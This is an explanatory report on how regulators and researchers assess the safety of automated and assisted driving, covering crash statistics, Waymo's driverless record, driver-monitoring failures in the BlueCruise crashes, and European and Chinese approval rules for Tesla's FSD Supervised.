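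The benchmark depends on which deaths are counted. The 745 deaths include cyclists who fell without being hit, and Statistics Netherlands attributes 31% of cyclist deaths from 2021 to 2025 to falls and similar accidents. Excluding that 31% lowers the rate to about 4.9 deaths per billion kilometres and raises the required distance to about 610 million kilometres. The European Transport Safety Council's *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (2026) puts the average for 20 EU countries at 5 deaths per billion kilometres, including single-cyclist deaths.

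Cars could cover either distance after the system is approved. The 40,000 cars had averaged only 600 kilometres each with the system, and they would reach a combined 540 million kilometres if they averaged 13,500 each.

The RDW does not define "relevant" in its explanation, so a record of "no relevant incidents" could still include crashes, such as a scrape in a car park or a collision that another driver caused. The limit of 125 per billion kilometres applies only to events that the RDW would have counted.

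The RDW also compared the test cars with recent Teslas that did not have the system. This is fairer than comparing them with all Dutch traffic, because new cars protect people better than old ones. If the comparison used fairly common events, it could have shown something useful in far fewer kilometres. The explanation does not name those events or give the results, and the RDW notes that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. The RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs. If all of them had gone perfectly, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate for runs of that kind.

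### Needing fewer miles

Counting more frequent events is the simplest way to reduce the distance required. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a maker needs about a seventieth of the driving. But the result applies to deaths only if injuries and deaths rise and fall together, and a new kind of driver may change the ratio. *Safety Impact*, a set of crash statistics from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, shows that the reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Very minor events may be even less useful for estimating deaths. In 41% of the Waymo collisions with vehicles or objects that the company analysed, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

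Simulation lets a manufacturer test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructed crashes involve only mistakes that humans make, so they cannot show whether the software would cause a crash that no human would have had.

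A simulator may also leave out the glare or dirt that confuses a real camera, or make pedestrians more predictable than real ones. Simulating more driving makes the estimated crash rate more precise, but it does not correct the errors these differences cause.

Scenario sampling concentrates tests on situations where a crash is likely. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), for instance, assesses how vehicles respond to a stopped vehicle that partly blocks their lane. The saving can be enormous. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once per million kilometres, and a maker tests 300 versions of this without a collision. The rule of three limits the failure rate to 3/300, or 1% of encounters, so the limit for collisions of this kind is:

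1 per million km × 1/100 = 1 per 100 million km

Ordinary driving would take 300 million kilometres to show the same thing. But the calculation relies on the estimate that children run out once per million kilometres. If they run out ten times as often near schools, the limit there is ten times higher. The 300 versions must also represent real encounters, including children in unusual clothes and cars on wet roads. The result covers only this scenario. A test programme built on the same assumptions as Uber's software would have left out people who cross away from a marked crossing, as Elaine Herzberg did.

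Prior evidence can also stand in for some of the driving. Bayesian statistics combines what an observer believed before a test with what the test showed. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Applied to distance, this means that a system with 24 million clean kilometres has only an even chance of driving another 24 million cleanly. An engineer who trusts the design can reasonably be more confident, but the extra confidence comes mostly from that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. They need to have essentially that much confidence in the program before testing begins.

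A maker's past successes are only limited evidence that its next product will be safe enough. If a company's five earlier products all met the target, and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives the sixth a 6/7 probability of meeting it, and so about a 14% chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

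*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference and "confidence bootstrapping". The first, which some researchers proposed in response to Kalra and Paddock, simplifies the use of prior evidence without overstating safety. The second uses the safe operation of a small fleet to justify a larger one. By the formula above, a fleet that has driven 24 million kilometres without an event has a 91% chance of driving the next 2.4 million without one, so a company that expands in small steps takes a limited risk at each step. Bootstrapping can mislead if the company moves to harder roads or changes the software, and other road users share the risk without having agreed to it.

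### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo expanded its driverless service city by city. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then moved into San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, a distance that would have taken Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars more than 12 years.

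Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. These counts include crashes that were other people's fault.

No test before release could have measured these driverless crash rates directly, because test cars almost always carry a trained operator who takes over when something goes wrong. The developer then has to work out whether the car would have crashed without the operator.

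Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data behind its calculations. The human crash rate is harder to establish because many people never report their crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, its cars' injury crash rate is still about three-quarters lower than the human rate. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day, and it excludes freeways. None of the cities gets much snow.

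It also combines every software version since the service began. The result is strong evidence about the safety of Waymo's service so far, but only indirect evidence about future updates.

An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers used crash reports to count only the crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 4% higher than for humans but the sample was small.

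Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population.

It is not yet clear how Waymo compares with human drivers on fatal crashes. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but at the 2013 national fatality rate, only about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to make the comparison.

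These results do not apply to other companies' driverless cars, which use different software and sensors. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

They carry over even less to driver-assistance systems. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A supervised car's crash rate depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver fails to correct it. Suppose the software makes one such mistake every 10,000 kilometres and drivers catch 999 out of 1,000. The car then crashes once every 10 million kilometres. If an update makes the mistakes ten times rarer, but drivers relax and catch only 98 out of 100, the car crashes once every 5 million kilometres, twice as often as before.

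## Judging a system that depends on an attentive driver

A regulator cannot judge a driver-assistance system by testing the software alone, because safety also depends on whether the driver corrects the software's mistakes. The owner's manual for Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, calls it "an aid". If the software makes the car speed or run a red light, the driver is normally held responsible.

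Depending on an attentive driver doesn't protect the maker completely. NHTSA can treat a design that invites misuse as a safety defect, and in 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention. But the maker never has to show that the software could drive safely by itself, only that it is a reasonable aid to a driver who is watching.

Aircraft makers also rely on people, but only where a clear warning gives the crew time to act. A car cannot warn its driver about a hazard that its sensors have not detected, so the driver has to notice it unprompted. Drivers also get no training for that job comparable to what airlines give pilots.

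### Attention over a month

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. If software needs correcting once every 10,000 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year with it will have to step in once or twice a year. Each uneventful trip gives the driver a fairly good reason to expect another. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told a hearing that "humans are poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" (Shepardson, 2026).

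*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks as they drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and holds a set speed but requires hands on the wheel. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to use a phone or other device, or to have both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. This behaviour increased from the first half of the trial to the second in two of the three groups, and was common throughout in the third. According to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. PropertyCasualty360's *partial automation causes drivers to let focus slip* (2020) reports that drivers in an earlier trial were more than twice as likely to become disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist.

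These are small trials of an early system. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes the same limitations in most of the research, and adds that some participants were new to their cars. But later systems do not seem to have solved the problem. Reagan and colleagues (2025), whose work the NTSB cites, found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later-generation system, which steered for longer stretches, than with an earlier one from the same carmaker.

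Drivers may limit the harm from inattention by choosing when to use the automation. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers reported more side activities as they gained experience, but also said they were less likely to use the automation where driving was riskier.

### How driver monitoring works, and how drivers defeat it

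The older kind of driver monitoring uses a torque sensor, which measures how hard a hand twists the steering wheel but does not detect where the driver is looking. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and the sensor registered the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time.

If the driver ignores the first reminder, the warnings escalate. The car may eventually slow down, and the software may then block the driver from using the system for a while (lockout). Researchers tracked all these stages in 14 first-time users of such a system, who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* states the main result in its title. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average in everyday driving with torque-based monitoring.

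Newer systems add a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the fullest public description of one, the system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. After the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, it adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. But a 0.2-second glance at the road normally resets the timer. A driver could therefore keep looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time, and never get a warning.

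Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, demands much more for its top ratings:

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Limit on repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

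Even these rules allow a lot of inattention. If a 2-second look at the road resets the count, a driver who alternates such looks with 2.9 seconds of looking elsewhere can have eyes off the road 59% of the time. Still, a driver is far more likely to notice a stopped car in a 2-second look than in a 0.2-second one.

Some drivers deliberately deceive the sensors. A weight on the steering wheel can imitate a hand, and Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes Tesla owners who defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep or otherwise disengaged at the wheel of a Tesla. One owner who sleeps while the software drives told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

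### Two crashes with BlueCruise

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at almost 75 mph, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away, though another driver ahead of them had changed lanes in time.

The monitoring system recorded that the Ford driver spent 4 of the last 5 seconds before impact looking at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. He looked at it three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and glanced at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds after each look. The software classified him as attentive. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of 10. He had also received two warnings in those 30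 seconds, the second of them 8 seconds before impact, so a warning can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without restoring his attention for long.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was worried that it would brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not act, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to do so in these conditions. At that speed, the driver therefore had to avoid a stopped car without help from either system, and the manual did not specifically tell him so.

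Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died. The Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Alcohol had impaired its driver, cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and she was probably using her phone.

For the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was watching the road. An image from its camera shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in an identical model and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. Ford designed the system to detect only distraction, so it also could not detect alcohol.

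The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers, who had relied too much on the automation, but it also criticised Ford's design. BlueCruise can be used with emergency braking switched off. Ford's optional speed-limiting feature lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, and BlueCruise runs at up to 113 mph in the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". If so, the cars behaved as Ford had designed them to, much as MCAS followed the rule Boeing had written. Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson.

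### The rules that the NTSB recommended

The NTSB can investigate and recommend but cannot regulate. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require three things of every new car capable of Level 2 driving:

- driver monitoring that adds up short looks away, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and repeats its warnings quickly
- recorders that store what the driver-assistance system was doing before a crash
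- a wireless link that tells the manufacturer about serious crashes.

It also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending. Ford promised "serious consideration". The letters requested answers within 90 days, by mid-July. The list of open recommendations in NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated on 21 April, shows no reply to the new ones. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's monitoring with the camera covered or the driver in sunglasses. Neither the agency nor Tesla immediately responded to requests for comment,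 according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop driver-monitoring standards with SAE International, which never replied to the board. NHTSA now says it has the expertise to write them without SAE, and it presented early research in November 2025. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so the technology is mature enough for some kind of rule.

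### Safeguard ratings and crash rates

Without a federal standard, the main American comparison comes from insurers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable (the Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. According to PropertyCasualty360, the poor ones included BlueCruise, Autopilot and an early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. To earn a good rating, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate several kinds of warning, involve the driver in lane changes and disable the automation if the driver unfastens the seat belt.

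The NTSB says that IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against other makers' systems. A system can compare well and still be poor if most of the others are poor too. The two organisations also disagreed about some of the vehicles they both rated. The IIHS rating measures whether a car has sensible safeguards, but only crash data would show how much they help.

The crash data so far are discouraging. Cicchino (2024), of IIHS, compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, she found that the automation did not reduce crash rates, and concluded that it was mainly a convenience. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer software. The study also does not show that the automation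 caused crashes. But emergency braking roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, and the study would probably have detected an effect that large from partial automation.

### Can monitoring keep up with better software?

The Dutch authority, the RDW, holds that monitoring can make supervision reliable. It approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026, and Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they switch it on. The San Antonio crash somewhat supports the RDW's view, since a stricter rule on repeated glances would probably have produced an earlier warning. The case for the quiz is weaker, because the NTSB has not found unfamiliarity with the system to be a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations.

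Critics reply that drivers supervise automation less well as it improves, and the experiments on attention mostly support them. Design can partly counter this. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to sharing the steering with the car were more willing to take an active role in difficult situations. The NTSB considers such designs a stronger remedy than warnings, but they help only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

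An update can make a car safer overall even if drivers pay less attention. If it makes dangerous mistakes ten times rarer, drivers who used to miss one in 1,000 of them can miss up to one in 100 before the car becomes less safe. By the rule of three, drivers would have to catch 300 mistakes in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100. At one mistake per 100,000 kilometres, that would take about 30 million kilometres of driving.

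Staging mistakes would be much quicker. Researchers could recruit 600 experienced owners and randomly give half the old software and half the new, with the same monitoring. After several months of ordinary use, each would drive a long, uneventful stretch of closed road and then come upon a dummy car that the software had been set not to brake for. Each driver could take part only once, because they would expect the dummy the second time. If the RDW is right, few drivers in either group should hit the dummy, and the two rates should be about equal. If drivers with the new software fail to catch 2% of such mistakes, about six of the 300 would hit the dummy, and the chance that none would is well under 1%. A third group with stricter monitoring would show how much the warnings help.

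Volunteers on a test track will be sober and unusually alert, so the trial would probably understate the problem. A manufacturer could check the result on public roads by sending stricter warnings to a random half of its cars and comparing serious crashes between the two halves. The comparison would need to cover all driving, with the system on or off, because drivers who find the warnings annoying may switch the system off.

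## Approving learned driver assistance before sale in Europe and China

In Europe, a carmaker must satisfy a national authority that its driver-assistance system is safe before customers may use it. UN Regulation 171 sets out what these systems must do. If a system does not fit the regulation, Article 39 of an EU law lets one country approve it provisionally while the others decide. In April 2026, the Dutch authority, the RDW, used Article 39 to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). EU countries are due to vote on the system on 15 December.

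### How Regulation 171 words its requirements

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, under the name "driver control assistance systems". The original version, which appears in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect on 22 September 2024. Its drafters accepted that no car will respond correctly to every situation, so they worded the requirements in three ways:

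| Wording | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The system shall…" | The car must always comply, including in every relevant test | Warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds |
| "The system shall aim to…" | The car should comply, but circumstances may prevent it | Avoid a collision when it detects the risk of one |
| "The system shall be designed to…" | Tests alone cannot settle the matter, so officials examine the design | Respond to traffic lights and stop signs |

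If a car falls short of an "aim to" or "designed to" requirement, the maker must explain why and show that the system is still free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a person driving unaided would pose in comparable situations.

The strictest wording mostly applies to things engineers can specify in advance, such as when a warning sounds or how much force a driver needs to override the steering (at most 50 newtons). Much of what a trained network does, such as recognising a hazard and choosing a response, comes under the softer wording. The softer wording is realistic about what tests can show, but it leaves a lot to officials' judgement, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same car.

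The rules on driver attention are among the strict ones. Above 10 km/h, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds and strengthen the warning by 8 seconds. By 13 seconds it must tell the driver to take over, and by 18 it must begin to stop. At 100 km/h, the car travels 500 metres in those 18 seconds. A look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds may count as renewed attention, as it did in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio. However, the maker must have a strategy for repeated short looks away.

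### Documents and company audits

A maker applying for approval must describe each function of the system, its inputs and outputs, its components and the outline of its software. It must also state the system's boundaries, the conditions in which the system is designed to help, such as certain types of road or weather. If the system cannot detect that it has crossed a boundary, the maker must justify why this is safe.

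The maker must also analyse what happens when a part fails, and when every part works but the software misinterprets its surroundings. The analysis must cover cyberattacks and foreseeable misuse by drivers. The maker may keep the detailed analysis on its own premises, where officials can inspect it.

The list of required documents does not include training data, although EASA's proposed aviation rules would require it to be examined. An authority could probably still ask for the data, because the manufacturer has to show how it arrived at the system's logic.

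Officials also audit the maker, which must have a safety management system consisting of procedures for writing requirements, testing, tracking and fixing failures, and releasing software. Independent internal auditors must regularly check that staff follow these procedures, and the maker must ensure that its suppliers have similar ones.

Approval under Regulation 171 resembles design assurance in aviation but is much less demanding. The carmaker chooses its own development method and officials confirm that it followed that method, but the regulation does not require the line-by-line tracing needed for the most critical flight software.

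### Track and road tests

Before the track tests, the maker declares how fast the car can travel and still avoid a collision without the driver's help. It declares a separate speed for each scenario, such as a stationary car on a bend, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. Officials then run or witness tests based on those declarations. The regulation does not set one speed that every system must manage, but the car must have automatic emergency braking that meets a separate UN standard.

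Officials run each basic test at least twice. If the car fails one of the two runs, it gets a third, and it passes if it succeeds in two. Suppose a car stops for the pedestrian dummy with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. Its chance of passing is:

p² + 2p²(1 − p)

| Chance of stopping on each run (p) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% |

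A car that hits the dummy in three runs out of ten would therefore usually pass. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the maker to supply evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90% of such tests, and officials may ask for more runs. By the rule of three, demonstrating a 90% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 runs without a failure.

Officials then vary the scene, for example with a smaller dummy or one that faces another way, to check that the car does not "unreasonably" change its behaviour. Because officials choose the combinations, a maker cannot prepare for the exact test as easily as for the mannequin in the American braking standard. Officials must also simulate the failure of at least one component, but not of several at once.

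For the public-road test, officials choose the route, time of day and conditions, and they must include places where the system is likely to perform poorly. They need to test it in only one of the countries where it will operate. This is a weakness when the software has learned from examples, because road markings, signs and driving habits differ across Europe.

### Later amendments

Governments have since filled the gaps that the 2024 text left for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes a first set of amendments that provides for both. In June 2026, governments adopted a further set, the 02 series, and a separate regulation for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

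At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the existing rules before expanding them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and did not respond to safety problems. This explains why the rules kept changing but does not show that the new uses are safe. Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver monitoring in the 02 series but thought the series might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

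Governments have also had to allow for trained networks that pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal that clarifies how repeatability applies to algorithms that do not follow written rules. The proposal would also let drivers keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads.

### Article 39

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the main EU law on vehicle approval, lets a manufacturer apply for approval of a new technology that is incompatible with an existing rule. The manufacturer must explain the conflict and supply test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as the rule requires.

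An authority that accepts this proof may grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country. It must send its reasons and the test results to the European Commission and the other member states. Any other member state may then accept the approval for its own territory by notifying the authority in writing. Article 39 does not require these states to run their own tests. According to RDW, Ford used this route for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways.

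The Commission can extend an approval to the whole EU if a committee of member states agrees. It may limit the number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months. Under Article 40, the Commission must then immediately start adapting the rules to the new technology. If the exemption concerns a UN regulation, the Commission must propose an amendment to that regulation.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, objects to this combination. It argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that officials who vote on one company's product end up making a major policy decision behind closed doors. ETSC is largely right about the secrecy. The effect on policy is less certain, because the Commission would only propose the change to Regulation 171, and other governments would still have to agree to it.

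### The Dutch approval of FSD Supervised

RDW worked on FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its staff tested the system for over 3,000 hours, about as much as one full-time crew could do in that time. They drove on test tracks and public roads, including busy city streets, and in extreme weather. They also completed more than 1,000 test runs under European rules.

RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. For comparison, it used data from recent Teslas without FSD Supervised.

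RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It had to use Article 39 because the system did not fully comply with Regulation 171 (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to steer at once. If a driver keeps looking away, the car warns them repeatedly and eventually blocks the system temporarily.

According to RDW, the European software differs from the American version and is not directly comparable to it. This makes American crashes, or a good American safety record, weaker evidence about whether the European approval was justified.

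Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June. By early December about a dozen countries had recognised the approval, including Italy, though most were small.

### The dispute over the evidence

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence that the system improves safety and that its driver monitoring works. ETSC asked how the car can tell whether a driver's hands are free to take the wheel, and what happens if one is holding a phone. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system in other countries and at night, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would rely too much on the system after weeks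 or months of use.

ETSC also asked whether RDW had known about two American investigations and what Tesla had changed in the European version of its software. One investigation concerned the software running red lights, and the other concerned its failure to warn drivers when glare or similar conditions impair its cameras.

RDW published a fuller explanation in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. It described the amount of testing, the range of conditions and its supervision of the cars in use. It temporarily requires monthly reports on these cars instead of yearly ones. But it did not publish the results of the comparison with other Teslas or explain how it had assessed long-term reliance on the system. It said commercial confidentiality limited what it could disclose.

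Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold source code or a detailed description of how to defeat the driver monitoring, but a weaker one to withhold crash rates. Waymo, for example, publishes its crash data without revealing its software.

RDW also weakened its main safety claim. In April it said strict driver monitoring made FSD Supervised "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it said the system was "at least as safe" as the others. The June claim is closer to what Article 39 requires.

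Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the system with:

| Source of the comparison | FSD Supervised should be at least as safe as, or safer than… |
|---|---|
| Regulation 171 | A person driving unaided in comparable situations |
| Article 39 | A system that meets the rule from which Tesla wants an exemption |
| RDW's statements | Other driver-assistance systems |
| ETSC's questions | A car with only the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires |

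ETSC is asking for more than Article 39 requires, because a system could be as safe as existing driver assistance without adding to the protection that emergency braking provides. The question is still fair, because RDW has said that using the system correctly makes "a positive contribution to road safety". IIHS research on earlier systems found no such benefit, and people who use these systems for weeks often stop using them correctly.

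Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reported on emails in which some other regulators were markedly sceptical of the technology and its claimed safety benefits. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, according to ETSC. In October it published a long account of Tesla's lobbying for approval. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, notes that experts who examined Tesla's own safety study for Reuters said it provided no evidence for the company's claim that the system saves lives.

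RDW's decision may still have been right. RDW says it validated the data it used and did extensive testing of its own, so a poor study by Tesla need not have affected the decision. But outsiders cannot check the result, and such checks are more important when an applicant has lobbied.

### The vote planned for 15 December

As of 5 December 2026, the committee had not voted on the system. It had discussed the system in May, and a vote expected in October was delayed. In November, the Commission postponed the next meeting to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

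Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Countries with more than 35% of the population can therefore block it. Germany and France together have about a third, so their positions matter far more than those of the small countries that accepted the Dutch approval early.

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said in October that he would push for fast approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system across the EU. His ministry had agreed with Tesla that the system could drive up to 10% above the speed limit. He said that if the EU did not approve the system, Germany would look at what it could do alone.

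France had been one of the strongest critics of Tesla's assisted-driving system, mainly over speeding and driver monitoring. It initially opposed the system in its existing form and said in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

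Regulation 171 prohibits a system from letting drivers set a default margin above the speed limit. Tesla originally allowed a margin of up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The current maximum is 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone, and the margin resets to zero each time the car starts. That is a large improvement, but governments would still be approving software that can exceed the legal limit at the driver's request. Sweden has also objected to how the system handles speed limits.

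Claims Journal reports that a rejection would invalidate the Dutch approval and those that other countries based on it. Under Article 39, this would happen only if the Commission formally refused authorisation, and RDW would have to revoke its approval six months later. A vote that fell short could instead lead to further negotiation.

Article 39 lets makers keep selling cars built before a provisional approval ended, in any country that had accepted the approval. That makes sense for a new kind of headlamp, which nobody would want to remove from finished cars. The rule is less clear for software that Tesla could switch off remotely in cars already on the road.

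### China's mandatory standard

China has been writing a national standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2 systems. The work became more urgent after a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province on 29 March 2025, killing three university students. According to data that Xiaomi released, the car was approaching roadworks at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on. The system warned of an obstacle only seconds before the crash. The driver took over and braked, but the car was still travelling at about 97 km/h shortly before it hit the barrier.

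In April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do. In September it published a draft of the mandatory standard. The draft covered systems that stay in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. It required cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and combined track tests with public-road tests.

The ministry proposed that the standard take effect in 2027. China was still developing the standard in January 2026, when its representative questioned the frequent changes to Regulation 171.

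The Anhui crash shows why monitoring the driver may not be enough. Even an attentive driver may be unable to avoid a barrier at motorway speed if the car gives only a few seconds' warning and the driver has not already seen the danger. A useful standard must therefore also test whether the software detects roadworks early, or slows the car when its detections are uncertain.

Tesla began sending its driver-assistance software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, after regulatory hurdles had delayed it.

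### What each regime demands before sale

| | Who must approve the system | Evidence about its driving | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody | No federal standard for Level 2 driving | No federal standard |
| Regulation 171 | A national authority | Documents, a company audit, and track and road tests | Warnings within set times if the driver's eyes or hands leave the task |
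| Article 39 | A national authority provisionally, then the Commission | Tests proving safety at least equal to the rule the system departs from | Whatever the authority accepts as equally safe |
| China (2025 draft) | The government | Track and road tests | Checks on hands and gaze |

None of these regimes sets a maximum rate of crashes or missed pedestrians. European officials examine a sample of the system's behaviour and how carefully the maker developed it, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This provides much weaker proof than a laboratory test of a tyre, but considerably more than an American regulator sees before a Level 2 system goes on sale.

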